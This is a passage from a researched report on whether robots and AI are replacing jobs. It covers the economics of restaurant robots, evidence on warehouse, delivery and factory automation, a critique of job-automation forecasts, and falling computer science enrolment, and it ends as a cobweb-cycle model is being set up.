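Sweetgreen also doesn't intend to put the Infinite Kitchen machine in every restaurant, because many older ones are small and expensive to convert. It planned to open about 15 restaurants in 2026, roughly half of them with the machine, according to PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line*.

So far, the machines have not reduced labour costs across Sweetgreen. Labour took 29.2% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.5% a year earlier. Only one restaurant in nine has the machines, so higher wages or weaker sales elsewhere could easily hide savings there. Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026) reports that sales at existing restaurants were still falling in the third quarter, partly because an outbreak of the intestinal infection cyclosporiasis kept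 customers away.

Wonder is the more ambitious of the two. It runs more than two dozen restaurant brands from shared kitchens, so one bowl line can serve several of them. The first line, in Manhattan, makes food for six brands. Wonder plans to install the line in "tens of locations" in 2027, Fast Casual reports, while an earlier report cited by PYMNTS put the number at 50 to 100. The company also wants 100 locations in Texas by 2027 (Sunil, 2026, *Wonder plans Texas expansion, launches $10-a-month platform ahead of potential IPO*).

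Lore has said that three people can run all the restaurants in one Wonder kitchen late at night. He said this before any Wonder kitchen had a bowl line, so the small crew can't be a result of that machine. Wonder was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to describe its plans optimistically. Even if it installs 100 lines in 2027 and Sweetgreen has 40, fewer than one in a thousand American fast-food outlets would have one.

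### Does a robot fryer pay for itself?

A restaurant that rents Flippy breaks even when the labour it saves is worth as much as the rent. In 2022 the rent was $3,500 a month, according to Prakash. At $22 an hour, roughly what it costs a California employer to pay the $20 fast-food minimum wage plus payroll taxes, Flippy had to save

3,500 ÷ 22 = 159 hours a month, or 5.3 hours a day

Rogelberg reports that the price had risen to about $5,000 a month by 2026. The last column below also includes the 2022 installation charge of $5,000, spread over three years, and an assumed half hour of extra cleaning a day.

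| | 2022 rent | 2026 price | 2026 price with other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $3,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Installation | – | – | $139 |
| Extra cleaning | – | – | $330 |
| **Monthly cost** | **$3,500** | **$5,000** | **$5,469** |
| Hours to save per month | 159 | 227 | 249 |
| **Hours to save per day** | **5.3** | **7.6** | **8.3** |

If the robot is also out of order for one day a month, it has to save 8.6 hours on each of the other days. One day a month may be too pessimistic, since Miso claims that Flippy works 99% of the time, but a breakdown on a busy Friday costs more than an average day's labour. Where labour costs only $16 an hour, the robot has to save 11.2 hours a day even without breakdowns.

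Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, told Rogelberg that Flippy costs less than "the equivalent human". A full-time employee at $22 an hour costs about $3,800 a month, so this is true only if Flippy does the work of more than one person. It might in a restaurant with long opening hours. If a restaurant staffs its fryer for 16 hours a day and Flippy does 60% of the work, it saves 9.6 hours and just pays for itself. If the restaurant staffs the fryer for ten hours, Flippy saves six hours, which isn't enough to cover its cost.

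The saved time also has to come in blocks long enough for a restaurant to cut staff hours. If Flippy frees a cook for four minutes at a time, the manager can't send the cook home, though the cook may do something else useful. Miso advertises that restaurants can move staff to more valuable work. That could be a good reason to rent the robot, but restaurants would then cut fewer jobs than the saved hours add up to.

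Miso also counts faster service and less wasted food as benefits. It says an independent analysis found more than $75,000 in extra yearly profit per location. If that is after the $60,000 annual fee, the total benefit is more than $135,000. Reaching that through labour savings alone would take almost 17 hours of saved work a day, so extra sales and less waste must account for much of it. If the figure is before the fee, the restaurant keeps only a little over $15,000. Customers' decisions suggest that the benefit is often smaller or less certain than the advertisements imply.

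The rental price may not last, either. Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2026) shows that the company took in $514,798 in 2025, spent almost three times as much on providing its products and lost about $19.5 million overall. Investors are in effect paying for part of the service. To cover its costs, Miso would need many more customers or higher prices, and higher prices would make it harder for customers to break even. But Hull says the arm itself, which cost $80,000 to make five years ago, now costs 80% less, or about $16,000.

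### What happened to restaurant jobs

Restaurant employment doesn't show the losses that would occur if machines were replacing workers on a large scale. Fast-food and fast-casual restaurants had about 79,000 (2%) more jobs in early 2026 than before the pandemic, according to National Restaurant Association figures cited by Rogelberg. Full-service restaurants, where robots are least able to do the work, had 210,000 (3.7%) fewer. Customers' habits and a shortage of workers explain that difference better than robots do.

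California provides a stronger test, because in April 2024 it raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. At the higher wage, a robot can cover its cost by saving a fifth fewer hours of work. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025), in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, found that fast-food employment in the state fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country in the year to September 2024, or by 3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends. Their median estimate, which is larger than 2.7%, implies a loss of about 18,000 jobs. Reich and Sosinskiy, at the University of California, Berkeley, found no job losses and a small rise in menu prices.

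The results differ largely because researchers chose different restaurants for comparison and treated trends that began before the wage rose differently. Neither result shows that robots replaced people. If jobs did disappear, employers could have cut opening hours, asked staff to do more or installed kiosks. There were far too few robot fryers to matter. Jack in the Box introduced the robot fryer Flippy in California in 2022 and gave up its only one 19 months after the wage went up.

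This fits older evidence. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and DePaul University found that minimum wage increases between 2000 and 2008 led restaurants to replace few workers with technology in the short run, Reuters reported. The average restaurant had slightly more workers in 2015 than in 2001.

### Warehouses, shops and deliveries

Warehouses are much easier to automate. A company can design the building around its robots, keep people out of their way and use the same equipment at hundreds of sites. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, when it had about 1.5 million employees. Many of these robots carry shelves or containers to people, who pick out individual items.

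Amazon may need far fewer new workers as a result. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which the company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033. Amazon responded that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. It could avoid this hiring without dismissing anyone. Young programmers have lost work in much the same way, because companies hired fewer of them.

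Self-checkout has spread widely in shops, but it shifts the cashier's work to the customer, not to a machine. One employee can supervise several tills, which saves labour, though losses from theft and mistakes can cancel the saving. Partly because of these losses, the discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from about 12,000 of its roughly 20,000 stores in 2024. A shop can bring cashiers back more easily than a warehouse built for robots could be converted for people.

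Delivery robots have grown faster than kitchen robots. Serve Robotics had 2,000 of them in 20 American cities by the end of 2025, according to *Serve Robotics’ Q4 Revenue Jumps 400% to $0.9M*. If half the fleet was in service on average that quarter, the $0.9 million comes to about $10 a day for each robot in service, less than a courier earns in an hour in many cities. Serve expects revenue to rise from $2.7 million in 2025 to about $26 million in 2026, which would still be only $13,000 per robot if the fleet stayed the same size.

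*Wonder's delivery robots move past pilot phase* (Cansler, 2026) reports that Wonder extended its use of Avride's delivery robots to four markets in November 2026, a year after a first trial in Jersey City. Robots on public pavements face problems that warehouses can prevent. People in several American cities have kicked, beaten and defaced them, as The Business Times (2026) reports in *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first*.

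Humanoid robots are meant to use the same tools and spaces as people, so they could in principle remove the need for a different machine for each task. They are still at an early stage. In June 2026, Robot.com, which used to make delivery robots under the name Kiwibot, launched a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes (Popa, 2026, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*). It runs on AI from Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for controlling robots.

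In one of the longest commercial trials, Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit moves plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. In November 2025, about 17 months after the contract began, Agility announced that Digit had moved 100,000 containers. That is an average of about 200 a day, which a person could probably move in a morning. The work is also simpler than restaurant work, because the containers are all the same shape and don't spill.

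### What factory robots did to employment

Kitchen and delivery robots are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on total employment, so the best evidence comes from factories. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which specialised in industries that were adopting many robots, such as car making. To separate the effect of the technology from how well American firms were doing, they predicted each area's robot use from how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

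In areas that gained one more robot per thousand workers, the share of the population in work fell by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other areas, a loss of roughly six jobs per robot. Gains in other areas partly offset this, so Acemoglu and Restrepo put the nationwide loss at about three jobs per robot. The estimate depends on the assumption that areas with many car factories would have developed like other areas if they had not adopted robots.

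In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found, by contrast, that robots in Germany reduced manufacturing jobs but had no effect on total employment, because service jobs grew by a similar amount. They used employment records from 1994 to 2014. Robots did not make existing manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many of these workers moved to a different occupation with the same employer.

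The loss of manufacturing jobs came entirely from fewer openings for young people entering the labour market. As workers retired, factories could shrink without dismissing anyone, but more young people had to find work elsewhere.

The German finding closely resembles what has happened to young American programmers, though German employers have stronger legal and practical reasons to protect existing staff. It also weakens the argument that older workers' stable employment rules out AI as a cause, because employers adjusted to earlier machines through hiring too. Total employment held up in Germany partly because services absorbed the entrants, so how a young person fared depended on whether another part of the economy was growing.

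### Why machines spread more slowly than software

When GitHub improves Copilot, every customer can use the new version almost immediately, but robots have to be installed one building at a time. Miso says its latest Flippy robot can be in place overnight, but a single crew installing one a week would still need more than two years to put them in the 115 restaurants White Castle planned to equip. Restaurants also usually want a trial first, and Miso's trials have typically lasted about two years.

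A restaurant also has few sales to spread the cost of a machine over. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 a year to own and run. A warehouse that uses it for ten million items a year pays one cent per item, while a restaurant that sells 400 bowls a day pays 68 cents per bowl. A worker who makes 40 bowls an hour at $22 an hour costs only 55 cents per bowl, so the restaurant would lose money by switching to the machine, even though it would be a bargain for the warehouse.

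Low wages make this worse. A typical software developer costs an employer about three times as much per hour as a fast-food worker at $22, so saving an hour of the developer's time is worth about three times as much. Rogelberg cites a 2024 study by researchers at MIT, IBM and elsewhere which found that people were still cheaper than an AI system in more than three-quarters of cases. One of its examples is a bakery with five workers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their work visually inspecting the bread. Using AI for the inspection would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, much less than the system would cost.

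Cheaper AI won't by itself make robots cheap, because much of the expense is in the hardware. A 2025 Brookings Institution working paper by Marinescu and Kording found that robots are getting cheaper more slowly than AI software. In 2019, the investment firm ARK had projected that industrial robots would become 50% to 60% cheaper by 2025. By contrast, the expense-management company Ramp found that the price its customers paid for AI output fell by 75% in one year.

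Food is also hard for robots to handle because lettuce wilts, sauce splashes and pieces of chicken vary in shape. Zume's engineers needed months to get a robot to spread tomato sauce without splashing it off the pizza. A coding agent can make a mistake, run a test and try again without anyone noticing, but a robot that drops a basket of hot fries makes a mess and may burn someone. Cramped kitchens make it hard to keep people at a safe distance. Programmers can also undo a faulty change quickly, while a broken machine in a restaurant keeps customers waiting for their food.

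These obstacles are largely economic, and some are getting smaller. Higher wages or a shortage of workers would help robots pay for themselves. The Trump administration's immigration crackdown has hit restaurants particularly hard, according to Rogelberg. Miso points out that federal rules let employees under 18 operate Flippy, which gives restaurants more people to choose from for fryer shifts.

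Kitchens designed for machines could make a bigger difference. Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that firms get the full benefit of robots only when they redesign the whole system around them. Wonder is well placed to do this because it owns the brands, the kitchens, the bowl machine and the delivery service. It can choose recipes that suit the machine and combine orders from several brands to keep it running. At 1,200 bowls a day instead of 400, the $100,000 machine in the example would cost 23 cents a bowl, less than half the cost of making a bowl by hand. Most restaurants can't easily copy this because they have leases on small buildings, varied menus and owners with little money to invest.

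Better AI for robots could remove the need to redesign everything. If one robot could learn to fry, fill bowls and wash dishes, a restaurant could spread its cost over the whole day's work, and manufacturers could sell the same model to kitchens, shops and warehouses. A software update could then improve all of these robots at once, as it does with coding agents. But factories would still have to build the robots, and owners would have to buy and maintain them, so even after a software breakthrough, restaurant workers would probably have more warning than programmers did.

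## How reliable are forecasts of job automation?

Forecasts of job automation have often been too high for some occupations and too low for others. The best-known academic forecast rated restaurant cooks as far easier to automate than software developers, and official statisticians have repeatedly underestimated how fast programmer jobs would shrink. Some forecasts also seem less accurate than they were because readers mistook estimates of what machines could do for estimates of how many jobs would be lost.

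### Four claims in one forecast

"AI will replace junior programmers" can mean that AI will be able to do their tasks, that firms will adopt it, that jobs will disappear, or that a particular graduate will be worse off. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Robots can already fry food, but hardly any restaurants have adopted them. Firms have widely adopted AI coding tools, but the United States has more software developers than it did when ChatGPT was released. But employment of the youngest developers has fallen, so a graduate may struggle to find a first job even though the occupation is growing.

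Uncertainty builds up along the way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most of a junior developer's tasks by 2030, a 60% chance that firms will then adopt it widely, and a 50% chance that the number of developer jobs will then fall. The numbers are invented. The chance that all three happen is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

Each step in the forecast is at least 50% likely, but the chance that all of them happen is only 24%. There is also a 24% chance that firms adopt AI but total employment holds up. If a graduate has a 40% chance of being worse off when developer jobs fall and a 20% chance when AI is adopted but employment holds up, the overall risk is 0.24 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0.2, or about 14%. A third of that risk comes from the case in which total employment holds up.

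### Offshoring in the early 2000s

Long before ChatGPT, programmers had heard that their jobs were about to disappear. In November 2002 the research firm Forrester predicted that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015, including about 473,000 in computing. The economist Alan Blinder later rated occupations by how easily their work could be moved abroad and put programmers near the top.

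Nobody kept an official count of the jobs that moved abroad, so Forrester's number can't be checked directly, but India's software industry did grow to employ millions of people. The number of American programmers fell by 30.4% between 1999 and 2009, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics article on occupations said to be at risk from automation. But that period included the technology crash of 2000–2002, and jobs for software engineers, as the Bureau then called developers, rose from about 700,000 in 2000 to 913,000 in 2010. Forrester was right that work would move abroad, but it was wrong to conclude that the United States would soon need few software workers.

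The headline figure of 3.3 million jobs also sounded large because it covered 15 years. It averaged 220,000 jobs a year, less than 0.2% of the roughly 130 million jobs in the country at the time.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Research on offshoring also supplied the method for the most famous automation forecast. *The Future of Employment*, published by Frey and Osborne in September 2013, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. It gave a timescale of "perhaps a decade or two", which would end between 2023 and 2033.

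Working with a group of machine learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine O*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as "high risk".

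When trained on half of the labels, the model predicted the other half well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This showed that the researchers' judgments were consistent, but not that they were right about the future. Some of the model's predictions also differed from the researchers' labels. The researchers had marked waiters as impossible to automate, but the model gave the job a 0.94 probability of being automatable, presumably because its ratings resembled those of jobs marked as automatable.

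Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation at 0.96 for restaurant cooks, 0.92 for fast-food workers, 0.48 for computer programmers and only 0.042 for developers of applications. They expected work that needs creativity or social skill to resist automation for decades. They also expected robots to have trouble handling irregular objects for another decade or two, which is hard to reconcile with the high probability for cooks.

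So far the technology has developed in nearly the opposite order. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) reviews the progress since then. In one experiment, people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones. In another, language models scored 82% on tests of emotional intelligence on which people averaged 56%. Coding agents now do much more of a developer's work than robots do of a cook's. The ranking was a bad guide to which work machines would do first, although this doesn't refute the score of 0.042, which was for complete automation.

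The scores were only slightly better at predicting employment. *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the American technology think tank ITIF, compared the scores with job growth from 2013 to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had scored 0.99, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest score, fell by 8.9%. Occupations with higher scores tended to grow more slowly, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth (0.26² ≈ 0.07).

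Broady and colleagues examined 70 occupations, chosen because AI was either very useful or nearly useless in them. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by an average of 3% in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk and 6% in those rated moderate-risk, while low-risk occupations did better. But the averages give every occupation equal weight, and employment of fashion models, a small high-risk occupation, more than doubled. Without fashion models, the average fall in high-risk occupations is also about 6%. Some occupations rated high-risk did shrink sharply, including telemarketers (−51%) and switchboard operators (−47%).

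*Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a study from the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, found a similarly weak pattern in Europe. Occupations rated as fully automatable were more likely than others to grow slowly or shrink, but the average decline was only 2%.

ITIF's title accuses Frey and Osborne of a prediction they hadn't made. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that number also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. But they encouraged the misreading by suggesting that readers could treat their probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-probability occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon".

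Other researchers have put the share of jobs at high risk far lower, at 9% or 14%, as Frey acknowledges in *Automation and the future of work*. The estimates differ largely because the studies use different methods. If half of all bookkeepers only enter data and the other half also advise clients, a study that scores whole occupations has to count all bookkeepers as automatable or none, while one that looks at individual jobs can count half.

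### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in every occupation ten years ahead, mainly from past trends. It has compared its projections for 2008 to 2018 with the outcomes. Frey and Osborne's scores, from the middle of that decade, are added for comparison.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food and counter workers | 0.92 | +13.7% | +29.7% |
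| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −2.9% | −41.3% |

The Bureau got the direction right for five of these six occupations but badly underestimated most of the changes. It projected combined growth of 7.8% for the 27 occupations in the comparison, and actual growth was 7.5%. The total was close because the errors largely cancelled out, so its accuracy is little help to someone choosing a single occupation.

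The Bureau of Labor Statistics was wrong about programmers again in the following decade. It expected their number to fall by 9% between 2019 and 2029, to 193,800. By 2024, its own figures showed that the number had already fallen by 43%, to 121,200. Changes of job title probably account for part of that fall.

The Bureau first overestimated and then underestimated the growth in developer jobs. It expected jobs for software engineers to nearly double between 2000 and 2010, but they grew by about 31%. It then projected growth of 30% for 2010 to 2020, but the number of developers had already risen by about half by 2018.

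### What AI company leaders predicted in 2025

The leaders of AI companies have made bolder predictions with shorter deadlines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known ones of 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations in March and to the news site Axios in May. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made one with a longer deadline on a podcast that spring.

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
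|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be "writing 90% of the code" (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, true at some firms |
| AI may write "essentially all of the code" (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2026 | Wrong for the industry |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% (Amodei) | May 2025 | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Has not happened, still open |
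| AI will generate 95% of code (Scott) | Spring 2025 | 2030 | Still open |

In October 2025, a month after Amodei's first deadline, agents were involved in fewer than one in ten pull requests on GitHub. That count leaves out code that people wrote with simpler AI tools, but it is hard to reconcile with AI writing 90% of code across the industry. Amodei said the same month that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. According to Broady and colleagues, Spotify has since announced that most of its developers only need to review code written by AI. The prediction was early for the industry, but it described where some firms were heading better than a sceptic would have expected.

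Even a correct prediction of the share of code AI will write would be little help in predicting jobs. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and AI adds another 900, AI writes 90% of the code, but the programmer writes as much as before. Scott similarly said that people would still do the more important part of software engineering.

The prediction about office jobs is a much stronger claim. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the early end of Amodei's range has passed without anything close to the predicted rise. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations fell by 11%, which is a serious loss but far less than half. Amodei's range extends to 2030, and because he said "could", a defender can call the prediction a warning even if it proves completely wrong.

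### Faster than its own forecasters expected

The range of opinion widened in late 2026. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, is at the fast end. Its members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match people in all areas, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

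Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded their own predictions, which few forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, however, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028.

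In August the group changed its forecast dates only slightly, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method had "huge weaknesses". That method relied on METR's time horizons, and nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need.

The larger change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been under 4% even in their fastest model. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will exist before 2028.

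Several methods give similar dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do gives late 2027, and researchers' own reports of their productivity give mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the estimates draw on recent data about one company. The authors also say that they published quickly, may have made modelling errors and don't yet know why their earlier model was wrong.

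Their milestones describe what AI can do, although the names can make this unclear. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Suppose that people alone produce 100 units of research, AI alone produces 120, and the two together produce 200. The company has reached the milestone, but it would lose 80 units by dismissing its staff. Mass dismissals would be a reasonable forecast only if people added almost nothing to what AI produces alone.

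### Organisations as the brake

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But even if AI designs new drugs faster, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials until someone finds a safe way to speed up the trials too. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

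They also doubt that progress on easily checked tasks carries over to open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They disagree here with the AI Futures Project, whose forecast depends on AI learning to choose worthwhile research as well as carry it out. METR's estimate of faster progress doesn't settle this disagreement, because it applied to well-specified tasks.

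Evidence from ordinary firms mostly supports Kapoor and colleagues, since output at the firms Chen and Stratton studied did not rise as much as coding speed. Yet slow reorganisation protects existing staff more than applicants, because a firm that needs years to rebuild its work around AI can still stop recruiting in a week.

### The Bureau's latest numbers

The official projections are the most cautious. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, forecasts that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, and computer and mathematical jobs by 7.3%. It also forecasts that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4.0%, or about 752,000, partly because of AI.

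The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that developer jobs will grow by 10%, assuming that customers will want more software for AI, robots, connected devices and security. A year earlier, it projected growth of 15.8% for 2024 to 2034 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The revision cut the expected number of new jobs by about a third, from 267,700 to 174,700. The Bureau also projects that programmer jobs will fall by 7.3% by 2035, according to Wagedex's *Software Developers*, which republishes its data. It projected a similar decline in 2019, and the number of programmers then fell by more than two-fifths.

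The Bureau expects technology to eliminate jobs in office work, sales and production, but it does not list food preparation among these groups. In its 2019 projections, it expected fast-food and counter jobs to grow by 11.4% over ten years.

The Bureau also expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers. Only about 18,500 of these are new jobs, and the rest replace people who leave the occupation. If firms filled 17% fewer openings than projected, employment would not grow. The total includes openings for experienced people, so it doesn't show how many beginners firms will hire.

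These projections assume only limited advances in AI. In *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected AI mainly to affect work that generative AI could easily replicate "in its current form". The Bureau generally adjusts for new technology only when it has convincing evidence of lasting change. That protects it from hype but makes it slow to recognise sudden change. The 10% figure is poor evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast because the Bureau did not try to estimate what would happen if AI learned to do all office work.

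### Forecasters' interests

Companies that sell AI benefit when customers and investors expect it to replace expensive labour, but they can also benefit from sounding reassuring. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in August 2025 that replacing junior staff with AI was a terrible idea. Amazon sells AI, so readers can't tell from a company's commercial interest alone whether it will predict more or less job replacement.

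Forecasters outside the companies also have interests. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and predicting that such AI will arrive soon makes its case more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues announced their views while launching an organisation to research the obstacles that slow AI's effects, and that research would matter less if the obstacles were overcome quickly. The Bureau has nothing to sell, but it failed to predict the collapse in programmer jobs, so forecasters without a stake in the outcome can also be wrong.

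### Questions to ask of a forecast

1. Is the forecast about what AI can do, what firms will adopt, how many jobs will remain, or who will be harmed? A benchmark result is evidence about capability only.

2. What exactly has to happen, and by when? "Half of entry-level office jobs" needs a list of jobs, a starting date and a source of data. Without them, supporters and critics can both declare victory in 2030.

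3. What does the forecaster assume? The Bureau assumes gradual change, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If an assumption fails, the forecast no longer applies.

4. How often has a change this large happened before? Only 9% of American jobs in 1999 were in occupations that went on to shrink by at least a quarter per decade, and 1% were in occupations that halved, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Programmers were in the 9%, so an unusual forecast can come true, but it needs better evidence than an ordinary one.

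5. How accurate were the same person's earlier forecasts? One way to score them is to take the probability given, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. A forecaster who gave 4% to something that happened scores (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. One bad score proves little, so the average over many forecasts matters more.

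6. Is the evidence independent? Five models that all use one company's data can share the same mistake.

7. What result would change the forecaster's mind? Somebody who expects AI to replace office workers by 2028 should be able to name what ought to be visible in 2027, such as falling employment among experienced developers as well as beginners.

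## What happens when students follow the job market into or out of a field?

American students are leaving computer science, so today's first-year students will compete with fewer graduates when they look for jobs. A slump can therefore be a good time to start a degree, but only if employers' demand recovers, and it is too early to know whether it will.

### The fall in enrolment

At four-year institutions, 12.4% fewer undergraduates were studying computer and information science in fall 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The drop was 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, while undergraduate enrolment in all subjects rose by 0.6%. Only about 46% of institutions had sent in data, according to Palmer and Knott's *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (2026),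 so the final figures, due in January, may differ.

In fall 2025, undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year institutions had already fallen by 8.1% to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). If the preliminary figure for 2026 holds, these institutions have lost nearly a fifth of their computing undergraduates in two years. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) gives a narrower count, covering only bachelor's programmes in computer science itself. That count fell from 232,539 students in 2024 to 206,442 in 2025, but was still 39% higher than in 2018.

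AI is not the only reason for the decline in computer science enrolment. A Clearinghouse researcher told Michigan Public (2026) that fewer international students were coming, which mattered most for master's programmes. At Berkeley, enrolment fell because the university limited places, according to California Magazine. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that the economist Jacob Light found a drop of about 4.6% in computer science class enrolment at the average college. Light treats the drop as a warning sign, not as proof that AI caused it.

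Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 students in October 2025. Among those studying for a bachelor's degree, 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, and 13% said they had already done so, according to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*. Among technology students at all levels, 70% had considered a change, compared with 52% of engineering students, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026).

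Gallup recruited the students from an online panel that anyone could join, so they may not be typical. The 13% also looks high. It would amount to roughly a million people nationwide, while computing lost only about 53,000 undergraduates at four-year institutions in 2025. Either most of the changes happened in other subjects, or students attributed to AI changes they would have made anyway.

### Where the students are going

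Health programs have gained most clearly, with undergraduate enrollment at four-year institutions up 6.2% in fall 2026. A year earlier, biology gained nearly 23,000 students at these institutions, and undergraduate engineering also grew. At the University of Vermont, applications for mechanical engineering rose more than 20% in two years while applications for computer science fell more than half, according to a newspaper column republished by Jewish World Review.

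Other students have moved to closely related fields. By fall 2025, nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or data analytics, which the federal classification of subjects did not list until 2020. Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s* reports that San Diego was the only University of California campus where computer science enrolment did not decline, and also the only one with a new AI major. Students in other subjects are also taking more computing classes. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University who is adding a minor in AI. Many of these students will be able to apply for some of the same jobs as computer science graduates, so competition for those jobs will probably fall by less than computer science enrolment has.

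Researchers disagree about whether students are avoiding AI-exposed degrees in general. Economists at Goldman Sachs scored more than 180 majors by the automation risk of the jobs recent graduates had taken. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* that enrolment in the 2025–26 academic year fell by more than 10% in both computer science and computer programming but rose by about 3% on average in health and engineering. Goldman found no link between risk and enrolment before 2024–25.

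Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They divided 39 groups of degrees into fifths by AI exposure and found that enrolment in the most exposed fifth was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Much of the disagreement comes from engineering, which Goldman counts as low-risk and Eckhardt and Goldschlag count as highly exposed.

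Comparing 2025 with 2017 also hides recent changes, because computing grew so much after 2017 that it was still larger in 2025 despite a sharp fall that year. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared 2025 with 2024 alone, more exposed degrees tended to grow less, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Students have clearly turned away from computing, but the evidence that they are avoiding exposed degrees as a whole is much weaker.

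### The cobweb cycle

If students choose a field based on its current pay but graduate four years later, the field can swing repeatedly between a shortage and a surplus of workers. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example. Demand for engineers jumped, but universities could not immediately train more, so pay rose. The high pay attracted a large class of students, and when they graduated, pay fell and employers stopped complaining of a shortage. Enrolment then dropped, which led to the next shortage.

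A simple model with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let w be graduates' pay in thousands of dollars and N the number of graduates in thousands.

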